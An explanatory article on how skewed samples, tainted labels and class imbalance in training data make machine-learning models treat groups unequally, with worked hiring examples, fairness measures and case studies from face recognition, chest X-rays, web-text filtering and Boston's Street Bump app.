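# Bias from training data: skewed samples, tainted labels and class imbalance

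## How a model learns from examples, and when its output discriminates

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from examples, such as old job applications paired with a record of how each hire turned out. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use such rules to sort people. These rules can treat groups unequally even if nobody who built them intended that. When the cause lies in the examples, the problem is usually called "bias from training data". A group may be largely missing from the examples, the recorded answers may be wrong more often for one group than for another, or one outcome may be so rare that the model hardly learns to predict it. These faults need different repairs, but they are hard to tell apart from outside because any of them can produce a model that fails the same people.

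In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe two hypothetical engineers. One builds a program that detects smiles in photographs and notices that it misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds images of women until the set has as many women as men, and the program gets better at detecting women's smiles. Her co-worker trains a model on people's ratings of job candidates to predict who is suitable, and it picks women much less often than men. He also adds many more women to his data, but the model's results don't change.

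The smile detector lacked data on women, so more data helped. The hiring model's examples recorded somebody's opinion of a candidate instead of the candidate's actual qualification. If the raters marked women down, new ratings will carry the same bias, and adding them only makes the pattern easier to learn. The later version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), replaces the smile detector with a hospital model that misses heart attacks in women, a more serious error that illustrates the same point. These cases are illustrations, but experimental results point the same way. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that wrong labels in a disadvantaged group reduce fairness considerably more than a shortage of its members does.

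### Features, labels and the search for a rule

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from. Each example has features, the recorded facts about a case, and a label, the recorded answer the model has to predict. For a lender, the features might be income, occupation, past debts and number of credit cards, and the label might be whether the person repaid an earlier loan.

Training is a search. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set it out in the standard form. Write xᵢ for the features of example i, yᵢ for its label, and f for a candidate rule that turns features into a prediction. The computer looks through a chosen family of rules for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

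L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

When labels and predictions are either 0 or 1, each term is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the sum is the number of mistakes. Restricting the rules to a chosen family matters because infinitely many rules would fit any set of examples perfectly, and most of them just memorize the examples and do badly on new cases.

The formula shows both engineers' problems. Every example has the same weight in the sum, so a group that supplies few examples contributes few of the mistakes that training tries to avoid, and a rule can do badly on that group and still keep the sum small. Training also checks the rule's output against yᵢ, the label somebody recorded, rather than against the true answer. As the information scholar Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written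 Testimony of Solon Barocas*), the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". Their example is an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model that learns from those decisions can learn to reject such graduates too, even if its data don't include applicants' sex or race.

### Nine thousand applicants

In an invented example, an employer has 9,000 applicants, 7,200 in group A and 1,800 in group B. Half of each group has a strong record and half has a weak one. Two thirds of the people with strong records would succeed in the job, as would one third of those with weak records. The groups differ only in size.

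| | Strong record, would succeed | Strong record, would fail | Weak record, would succeed | Weak record, would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (7,200) | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Group B (1,800) | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Suppose that the model has one feature, the record, and that every label is correct. Only four rules are then possible. Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone each produce 4,500 mistakes. Accepting only applicants with weak records produces 6,000. Accepting only those with strong records produces 3,000, so training selects that rule. Adding each applicant's group as a feature would not change the result, because in both groups most people with strong records succeed and most with weak records fail. The 3,000 mistakes occur because the record is an imperfect guide to success, and they fall on the two groups in proportion to their size.

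The measures researchers use to compare groups all start from counts like these. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here success in the job. It is one half in both groups (3,600 of 7,200 in group A and 900 of 1,800 in group B). The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies. It is two thirds in both groups, because the rule accepts 2,400 of the 3,600 people who would succeed in group A and 600 of the 900 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly identifies as having it. It is one third in both groups (1,200 of 3,600 in group A and 300 of 900 in group B).

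Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, turn such rates into fairness measures by subtracting one group's rate from the other's. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between true positive rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of each group that receive the positive decision, whether or not they would succeed. Both are zero here, as the rule accepts exactly half of each group. Other researchers prefer ratios. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, divide each group's rate by the overall rate. When rates are low, the choice between differences and ratios can greatly affect how large a disparity appears. If an employer accepts 4% of one group and 2% of another, the gap is only two percentage points, but members of the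 first group are twice as likely to be accepted.

Many models predict a probability before anyone makes a decision. Such a model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example, a model that gives every strong record a score of two thirds and every weak record a score of one third is perfectly calibrated in both groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes calibration from balance. Checking calibration across groups means testing whether group membership still predicts outcomes among people with the same score, while checking balance means testing whether it still predicts scores among people with the same outcome.

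A single figure for the whole population can hide how badly a rule performs on group B. Suppose a rule accepts the strong records in group A and rejects every record in group B. It makes 2,400 mistakes on group A and 900 on group B, 3,300 in all, so its accuracy is 63.3%, compared with 66.7% for the best rule. That loss of about three points might be mistaken for noise, but the true positive rate in group B is zero, compared with two thirds under the best rule.

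### When a gap amounts to discrimination

The example has equal base rates by design, so one rule can satisfy every measure at once. Real groups often have different base rates, at least in the recorded data. Suppose that only a fifth of group B would succeed and that the model still had a true positive rate of two thirds and a false positive rate of one third in each group. It would accept 40% of group B and 50% of group A. Of the people it accepted, a third would succeed in group B and two thirds in group A. The model would distinguish successes from failures equally well in both groups, but it would have a demographic parity gap of ten percentage points, and acceptance would be a weaker sign of success in group B.

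The share of a group that a model accepts equals the base rate times the true positive rate, plus one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates, they can have both equal error rates and equal acceptance only when the model's true and false positive rates are the same, which means it does no better than random selection. Brzezinski and colleagues note that many fairness measures exclude one another in this way, and they cite a count of 21 notions of fairness in the literature.

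How strongly a gap between groups suggests discrimination therefore depends on the decision being made. Suresh and Guttag observe that predictions independent of group membership might make sense in hiring, where the law can forbid an employer to consider sex or ethnicity, but would be inappropriate in medicine, where both can matter when interpreting a patient's symptoms. The decision also determines which errors cause harm. The true positive rate is the one to watch in hiring, because applicants suffer when a model wrongly rejects them, while the false positive rate matters more for defendants, who suffer when a model wrongly marks them as likely to reoffend. The recidivism tool COMPAS, which some US courts have used, had a significantly higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. People affected by the same system can also disagree about which error matters most.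 Suresh and Guttag point out that in predictive policing, a police force may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the people it polices may care most about false alarms.

The kind of harm also differs. Often the model affects who gets some good, such as a job, a loan or medical care, and the harm is that members of one group get it less often than they should. Suresh and Guttag, following earlier work by Barocas and others, call this allocative harm. In other cases the service works worse for some people, though nothing is being rationed. Hellström and colleagues cite a passport system in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photograph on the ground that "subject eyes are closed". A possible explanation, they suggest, is that its training set held too few pictures of Asian men. For a service like that, the natural measure is the error rate in each group, and the share of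 positive decisions has little meaning.

These two kinds of harm overlap. A heart-attack model that works worse for women denies care to some of them. Harm can also occur without a refusal or a malfunction. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that disproportionately displayed advertisements about criminal records next to African American names. The harm is allocative if a lender acts on such an advertisement, but the stereotype does damage even if no lender sees the advertisement, and none of the measures above would capture that damage.

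### Why a test can miss the fault

Developers test a model on data held back from training, because a model that had memorized its training examples would score perfectly on them. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, a lender with 1,000 records might use 600 for training, 100 to choose between versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Good results on those 300 show that the learned rule also works on unseen cases.

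Test results show how well a model performs only on unseen cases of the same sort. The 300 test records come from the same collection as the 600 training records, so they leave out the same people and were labeled by the same raters. Suppose a test set includes 100 women, 50 of them truly qualified for a job. The raters recognized 20 of these 50 and marked the other 80 women unqualified, while they rated the men correctly. A model that reproduces the ratings exactly has a measured accuracy of 100% and a measured true positive rate of 100% for each sex, so the measured equal opportunity gap is zero. But the model finds only 20 of the 50 qualified women, a true positive rate of 40%, and the real gap is 60 points. Splitting the results by group does not help, because the group figures rely on the same faulty labels. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) likewise observe that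 models that learn from prejudiced decisions seem to perform well by standard evaluation methods.

Missing people are an easier problem to detect, because separate results for each group can expose it if the test set has enough members of the group. Often it does not. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women. According to Suresh and Guttag, such women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common test collections. A program that failed on every one of them could still score 95.6% on IJB-A. Small numbers also make the group's own error rate unreliable. If women were 5% of the lender's 300 test records, one more mistake among those 15 women would raise their error rate by almost seven percentage points.

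A second, more accurate set of labels can expose faulty ones. Defrance and colleagues use one of the few datasets that have both. It covers 856 students, for whom researchers had gathered people's guesses about how each would do at school as well as the actual results. Defrance and colleagues train models on the guesses, as an organization with only human judgments would have to, and then check the models' accuracy and fairness against the actual results. They aim to challenge a familiar finding, that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. If the labels used to measure accuracy are biased, a model scores worse for departing from that bias, so some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from the labels. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the loss need not appear when the evaluation data are less biased. Defrance and colleagues concede that real data can test this only on a small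 scale, because datasets with two sets of labels are rare and usually small, and that some bias probably persists in the actual school results.

In other cases, the true answer may be impossible to obtain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that learning it might require releasing defendants whom a judge would detain, or leaving sick people untreated. Analysts of COMPAS instead used re-arrest within two years as a proxy, which depends on what the police did as well as what the defendant did.

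### Names for the faults

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) offers the simplest scheme in use for how examples can mislead a model, though the essay is mainly about how poorly US employment law deals with the unintended discrimination that results. Examples can be tainted, meaning that prejudice affected the earlier assessments that now serve as labels, or skewed, meaning that the set represents parts of the population out of proportion. The essay's example of a skewed set is from an employer with few older employees. If the older employees who excel have different credentials from the younger ones who excel, the model will mostly learn to value the credentials of the young.

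Suresh and Guttag make finer distinctions, listing seven sources of harm from data collection through to the model's use. The three that concern making a training set are representation bias, measurement bias and historical bias. Representation bias means that the sample includes too little of some part of the population for the model to work well on it. Measurement bias arises when the features or labels are poor stand-ins for what the developer wants to know, or when people produce them differently for different groups; arrests as a stand-in for crime are the usual example. Historical bias comes from the state of the world itself, so it remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate, but checking the data cannot settle whether that result would be acceptable.

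Suresh and Guttag also explain in these terms why the hiring engineer's remedy failed. One step in making a data set selects people from the population, and another turns each person's real qualities into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data changes the selection, but the new people's qualities are still recorded in the same way, so any fault in the recording remains. Similarly, improving the labels does nothing for people who are not in the sample.

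| Fault | Barocas and Selbst | Suresh and Guttag | Hellström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some groups appear too rarely or too often | Skewed examples | Representation bias | Sampling bias |
| Past decisions serve as labels | Tainted examples | Measurement bias | Historical bias |
| Annotators' prejudices enter the labels | Tainted examples | Measurement bias | Annotator bias |
| The label records a substitute for the real outcome | Defining the problem | Measurement bias | Specification bias |
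| The data record an unequal world correctly | Proxies | Historical bias | Historical bias |

The term "historical bias" is the most likely to cause confusion. Suresh and Guttag apply it to data that has been measured accurately. Hellström and colleagues quote that definition with approval, but they also use the term for past loan decisions that serve as labels, and reserve "annotator bias" for labels that people assign by hand to build the training set. However, a loan officer who turned down creditworthy applicants produced wrong labels that could in principle be corrected, whereas the share of women among chief executives is an accurate figure that somebody may not want to perpetuate. Anyone who uses one term for both risks trying to correct accurate records or accepting a loan officer's prejudiced decisions as accurate.

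The term "representation bias" causes a smaller difficulty. In statistics, a sample is biased if its proportions differ from the population's, but Suresh and Guttag's term also covers some samples whose proportions match. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults a medical model will serve and 5% of its training set, the model may still have too few of them to learn from, and Suresh and Guttag count that as representation bias. The 2016 slides list "sample size disparity" as a separate item. Group B above, a fifth of the applicants, would have 1,800 people in a proportional sample of 9,000, which is plenty, but only ten in a sample of 50.

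Class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than another, is not a separate category in either scheme. The concept comes from general machine learning, where researchers treated it as a technical nuisance whether or not the problem involved groups of people. Brzezinski and colleagues use two ratios to distinguish it from group size: the share of all examples that have the positive outcome, and the share that belong to the protected group. For the 9,000 applicants these are 0.5 and 0.2, so the outcomes are evenly balanced but the groups are not. If only one applicant in fifty succeeded, the first ratio would fall to 0.02 and the second would stay at 0.2.

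The terminology has not settled since. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treats "negative legacy" and "selective labels" as names for a single problem, in which an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were observed. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, catalog 30 types of bias and define bias as departure from a chosen standard, so what counts as a distortion in one application may be the intended result in another.

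## Checking who is missing from the sample

Checking a sample starts with deciding which population the model will serve, which is not always obvious. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its face-matching software, UK police can search about 19 million photographs of people in custody for a face from, say, a doorbell camera. As the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out, a false match affects somebody in the custody database, who may become a suspect. It does not directly affect the unknown person in the doorbell picture. These errors therefore affect people the police have photographed, who differ from the general public.

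The next step is to compare each group's share of the data with its share of that population. Black people made up 4.0% of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census, but accounted for 9.6% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used, which cover Asian, Black and white people. A training set with 4% Black faces would match the population of England and Wales but not the custody database.

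A check should also count combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, one of the face collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, about a fifth of the images showed people with darker skin. Only about a fifth of those showed women, so darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the whole. The groups shrink quickly with each characteristic added. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers for its test set. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, with about 17 people in each on average.

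Outcomes within each group also need checking against any available outside evidence, because a group can be present in the right numbers even when its sampled members differ from the rest of the group. Comparison with official figures also does not help much with people the data could never have included, such as those who don't carry a phone in a study that collects data by phone.

These checks matter because a skewed sample can cause unequal errors across groups in several ways, and the size of each group in the sample is a poor predictor of how much harm the skew will do.

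### Too few examples to learn from

A proportional sample of 50 from the 9,000 applicants would include ten members of group B, about five of them with strong records. Each of those five has a two-thirds chance of success, so there is a 21% chance that most of them failed. A model that learned a separate rule for group B would then reject its strong applicants. With 90 strong records, the chance that most failed falls below one in a thousand. Both samples are random and correctly labeled, but the small one is more likely to be misleading.

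Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for this effect in *Representation Matters* (2021). The expected error on group g is approximately

error(g) ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total across all groups. The constants σ, τ and δ and the exponents p and q must be estimated from experiments. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The second term shrinks with data from any group, because some of what a model learns about one group applies to others. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

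Suppose that σ² and τ² are both 1, both exponents are one half, and the floor is 5%. A group with 100 examples in a training set of 10,000 has an expected error of 10% + 1% + 5%, or 16%. Adding 30,000 examples of other people lowers that to 15.5%. Replacing 300 of the other people with 300 more members of the group lowers it to 11%. If everyone else belongs to one large group with the same constants, the large group's error rises by less than a fiftieth of a percentage point, since it still has 9,600 examples. Each extra example from a group reduces that group's error by less than the one before, so collecting more data helps most when it comes from small groups.

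The argument depends on σ being large. If the model learns the same thing from every group, σ is close to zero and the source of the examples hardly matters. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found that the best division of the data varied and was not always equal. They warned that the estimates were unstable. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with similar curves in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* Small changes in the data substantially changed the fitted constants, so they used straight lines instead. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why a shortage might matter than for calculating how many people to recruit.

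### One rule for everyone

More data, even accurate data, does not always help. Suppose 90% of a training set comes from group A and 10% from group B, different patterns predict success in each group, and the model has to use one rule for both. A rule that follows group A's pattern has an error rate of 5% on group A and 40% on group B. A compromise rule has error rates of 12% and 15%.

| Rule | Error on A | Error on B | Overall, 90% A and 10% B | Overall, equal shares |
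|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows group A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Compromise | 12% | 15% | 12.3% | 13.5% |

Training selects the rule with the fewest mistakes overall, which is the one that follows group A. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change that. The compromise makes fewer mistakes overall only when group B's share passes about 22%. A developer can reach that point by collecting more examples from group B or by giving the existing ones more weight.

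In the essay *How big data is unfair*, Moritz Hardt gives the example of a social network that tries to detect fake user names. Genuine names are usually common among white Americans, but in some ethnic groups few people share a name, so a model that treats rare names as suspicious will flag genuine names from those groups. If names from those groups are a tenth of the total, a model that misclassifies half of them and no other names has an overall error rate of only 5%.

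Hardt objects to the obvious remedy, a separate rule for each group, because it requires the model to act on a protected characteristic, which may itself be objectionable, and because people can belong to several overlapping minorities. He also notes that finding a combination of two simple rules can be computationally much harder than finding either one. A flexible model may be able to learn both patterns without being told who belongs to which group, but it still needs enough examples of each, so the shortage that Rolf and colleagues describe remains a problem.

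### When absence depends on the outcome

The most damaging gaps can be hard to see in a count of group members. Suppose an employer has complete data on group A but is missing some of group B's 1,800 candidates. In one case, nine in ten of the 1,800 are missing at random. In another, the data include all of group B's failures but only one in three of its successes, perhaps because the best candidates had other options and never applied.

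| Group B in the data | Strong record, succeeded | Strong record, failed | Weak record, succeeded | Weak record, failed | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 20% |
| Nine in ten missing at random | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 2.4% |
| Two in three successes missing | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 14.3% |

The random loss leaves group B with only 2.4% of the training set, but among its applicants with strong records, successes still outnumber failures by two to one, so accepting them is still the best rule. In the other version, group B keeps 14.3% of the training set, not far below its true share, but failures outnumber successes even among its applicants with strong records. A model that can tell the groups apart, directly or through proxy features, will then reject everyone in group B. If the model can't tell them apart, it will still accept applicants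 with strong records, because group A's much larger numbers outweigh group B's.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when the change happens. Let η be the share of people whose outcome differs from what the best possible rule predicts, and let β be the share of group B's successes that remain in the data. Among the people whom the best rule would accept, successes and failures then stand in the ratio β(1 − η) to η. The rule with the fewest mistakes rejects all of group B once

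β(1 − η) < η

In the example η is one third, so the change happens when fewer than half of the successes remain. If the features predicted success better and η were one tenth, it would happen only when fewer than one in nine remained. If η were zero, it would never happen, because no failures would be mixed in with the successes. Scarce successes therefore do the most harm where outcomes are hard to predict, as they usually are in hiring and lending. Blum and Stangl's result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more applicants through the same channel would not help.

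A test set from the same source would make the wrong rule look better. On the 1,200 people in the data, rejecting all of group B makes 300 mistakes (25%), while accepting those with strong records makes 400 (33%). Among the full 1,800 applicants, rejecting everyone is wrong half the time and accepting those with strong records is wrong a third of the time. The warning sign is group B's success rate, which is 25% in the data but 50% in reality. Recognizing it requires an outside reason to doubt the lower figure, because real groups can have different base rates.

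### Error rates in face recognition

The best-known evidence of harm to people missing from a sample comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, the programs misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, 12% of darker-skinned men, 7% of lighter-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Those products are no longer current, but the case for checking combinations of traits, such as sex and skin tone together, still rests largely on results like these.

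Police use face recognition programs to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The model in such a program turns each face into a list of numbers. During training, it learns to give similar lists to pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people. If few of the people in the training set are Black women, the model has few chances to learn what distinguishes one Black woman from another, and it may give similar lists to two different women. The program reports a match when the similarity between two lists passes a threshold. If the threshold is the same for everyone, a group whose members get similar lists will have more false matches.

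In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec program used for the UK's custody searches. It searched for pictures of the volunteers among roughly 180,000 police photographs, about 30,000 from each combination of sex and ethnic group. In 2026 the laboratory tested a Corsight program for live cameras, using footage of the volunteers walking repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the results. The table shows how often each program matched a volunteer to a stranger's photograph. The two companies' thresholds are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

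| Group | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Corsight, threshold 50 | Corsight, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.44% | 2.00% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 0.24% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0.35% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.52% | 2.93% |

Cognitec's false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was much higher than either figure, and the rate for Black men was much lower than 5.5%. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of groups. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, compared with 99.0% at 0.8. The people it missed at 0.9 were disproportionately Black men, whose true positive rate was 83.0%, compared with 90.1% for Black women. Which group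 fares worst therefore depends on whether one counts false matches or missed ones.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

At the stricter threshold of 55, the differences in Corsight's false alerts between groups were not statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the program equitable. But the test produced only seven false alerts, from three volunteers, and the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for about five of them. The laboratory acknowledges that this number is too small to reveal a difference between groups, so the result is weak evidence that no difference exists. At threshold 50, the laboratory expects a watchlist of 18,000 faces to produce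 a false alert for about one in 375 Black women who pass the camera. The laboratory cites police guidance that suggests a limit of one in 1,000.

None of these tests examined the programs' training data. The laboratory's reference photographs were balanced by sex and ethnicity, which rules out the explanation that some groups had more potential lookalikes in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the program the Home Office bought as a replacement, tested on the same pictures, found every volunteer and made no false matches in any group across a range of thresholds. Cognitec's errors were therefore avoidable with these photographs. They could come from the program's training data, design or age. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated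 Cognitec software* notes that the company released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since.

Most of these pictures were clear and well framed, so a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee one in practice. The replacement program also had gaps between groups outside its best range of thresholds, and at a very strict setting it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that some users had submitted blurred images or images with several faces.

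Some of the better evidence linking error rates to training data comes from comparing algorithms developed in different countries. In 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often ten to a hundred times more frequent for some groups than for others. East Asian faces usually had high rates, but a number of algorithms from China had low rates for them, presumably because their developers had more East Asian faces to train on. However, NIST did not examine the training sets and warned against reading its results as proof of a cause.

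Experiments that control the training data have given less support to the idea that balance is enough. In 2020 Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer trained 42 face recognition models on sets with seven ratios of men to women. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training set had more men than women. Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues reported in 2021 that training only on African faces led to less racial bias than training on a balanced set. These results suggest that some groups' pictures are harder to tell apart for reasons that equal numbers do not remove, though neither suggests that the composition of the data is irrelevant.

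Facial recognition can also be more accurate for Black people than for other groups. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, notes that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Computer Weekly reported that University of Cambridge researchers had found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other groups. The laboratory's Corsight test showed the same pattern, with a true positive rate of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men at threshold 55, though the differences between groups were not significant. The European Conservative's *Police Pause Facial Recognition After Higher Accuracy on Black Faces* repeats the Guardian's suggestion that the developer may have over-trained the algorithm on Black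 faces. That is speculation, but the complaint about unequal accuracy is reasonable, because greater accuracy doesn't benefit the people being sought, and it makes a Black person on the watchlist more likely to be caught than a white person.

### The share of women in chest X-ray data

Medical images allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change the mix of patients and hold everything else constant. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained models to detect diseases in two large public collections of chest X-rays. They used training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, and tested each model on both sexes. Models did worse on the sex that was underrepresented in training. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training set, models performed significantly worse on that sex, on average, than models trained on a balanced set.

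Later work has not always found the same thing. Alloula and colleagues cite studies by Weng and others (2023) and Čevora and others (2025), in which performance on women's medical images stayed constant, or sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training set rose. To find out why the results differ, they took models already trained on a mixed set of examples and trained each one further on 11 sets of equal size, in which a chosen group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The data included chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments, and the groups included patients of different ages and images from different sources.

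For some groups, their share of the training data made no difference. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. But the skin model was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included none of them. The researchers tested whether a group benefits from more data if it was scarce to begin with, if the model performs badly on it, or if its outcomes are unbalanced. None of these three common explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit.

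The difference between the model's internal representations of the groups did predict it. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. If images of men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the network learns from men will also apply to women, but if the lists differ, it needs examples of both. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a model classified each digit as odd or even. It performed well on a color that was missing from its further training, because color doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even, but it performed badly when digits above or below five were missing.

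Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the mix can matter when the internal representation is fixed. Let ε measure how far apart two groups' lists are for people with the same label, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If two models differ only in the mix of groups in their further training, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

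With ε at 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can move by at most four percentage points. The limit is looser for larger values, such as the ε of 0.17 between high and low digits in the digit demonstration, which would allow a change of 34 points. The practical case therefore rests more on the measured correlation between separation and sensitivity, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 in two large radiology models. In those models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy within groups by two to three points.

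These findings are hard to compare directly with Larrazabal's. Much of the later work adjusted only the last layer of a model that had already seen both sexes, and when Alloula and colleagues trained models more fully, the effects were up to ten times as large. They also studied only one finding on chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs, whereas Larrazabal's team averaged over many diseases. Their groups were coarse too, and a comparison of white with non-white patients could easily miss a shortage of one ethnic group. The researchers themselves worry that others will use the results as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups. Together, the studies suggest that a shortage of women can harm women's diagnoses but does not always do so, and that a developer can test for the danger before paying for new data.

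### What filters remove from web text

Language model developers usually start with a huge copy of the web and discard what they do not want, rather than choosing whose writing to include. This filtering can remove people from the sample even if the original collection included them.

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used collection of English web pages. Its creators had deleted every page that contained anything from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Dodge's team recovered the deleted pages and estimated the dialect of each one. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white American English. If African American English had made up 1% of the pages before filtering, and white American English nearly all the rest, filtering would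 have reduced the African American English share to about 0.6%.

The filter also removed pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people more often than pages that mentioned most other identities, and a substantial part of what it removed was neither sexual nor offensive. As with the applicants whose absence depended on their success, the deleted pages are not a random selection. If a word list removes health advice and news reports along with pornography, the model learns about a group from pages that don't represent it well. Collecting more of the web would not fix this if the same list were applied.

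Newer filters often score a page's quality with a model instead of a word list, but they also favor some writers over others. In 2024 Li Lucy and colleagues used 10.3 million descriptions that website creators had written of themselves to see whose pages ten filters would keep. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic. Filters meant only to select English text also excluded some English pages by writers from particular parts of the world.

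## Checking data from volunteers, phones and sensors

Many training sets contain records that nobody intended as a sample. Residents phone the city about fallen trees, apps log their users' locations, and hospital monitors store a reading every few minutes. These records may not cover everyone, but people can easily assume they do because there are so many.

Data from volunteers, phones and sensors need two separate checks. The first is who produces the records. If some residents complain more readily than others about the same broken sidewalk, the data will show more broken sidewalks where those residents live. The second is whether the instrument is equally accurate for everyone. An intensive care unit may measure every patient's oxygen level and still store readings that overstate it for patients with dark skin. The volunteers discussed here create records by calling, driving or carrying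 a phone, unlike the crowd workers whom companies pay to label existing data.

### Potholes and smartphone owners

Street Bump, an app that Boston's city hall sponsored to find potholes while people drive, is the best-known case of data that depends on who produces it. *By the People, for the People*, by Carrera, Guerin and Thorp, describes the version they designed. When a phone's accelerometer, the sensor that detects movement, registers a jolt above a set threshold, the app sends the phone's GPS position to a server. A driver who picks up the phone to answer a call can also cause a jolt, so the designers relied on repeated jolts at the same spot, from different drivers, to confirm a pothole.

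Requiring repeated jolts filters out false alarms, but it also makes the server more likely to miss potholes on streets that few users drive along. Suppose the server accepts a pothole after two jolts in a week. On average, app users hit one pothole four times a week and an identical one elsewhere once a week. If the hits come at random, the server has a 91% chance of accepting the first pothole in a given week and a 26% chance of accepting the second. If one jolt were enough, the chances would be 98% and 63%.

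In February 2013 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and visiting professor at MIT, used Street Bump as a warning in a talk to data specialists. According to CRN's *MIT Professor*, she pointed out that smartphones were more common in the wealthier parts of Boston and less common among older people. She argued that if the city relied on the app to decide which roads to fix, wealthy areas with young residents might get more attention than areas with older residents.

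By then, according to the White House's *Big Data* (2014), the developers had recognized the problem before launching the app and given it first to road inspectors, who cover all parts of the city equally, with the public's data added later as a supplement. This account rests on an interview with the project's former manager, but other evidence supports it. Two months before Crawford's talk, Moskowitz (2012) reported in *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston* that 25 municipal employees had tested the app. Carrera and colleagues also describe city staff as its main users, but their reason is that few members of the public would hear of the app and install it. They had put prototypes in the Android app store from 2010, so outsiders could have contributed data before the inspectors did.

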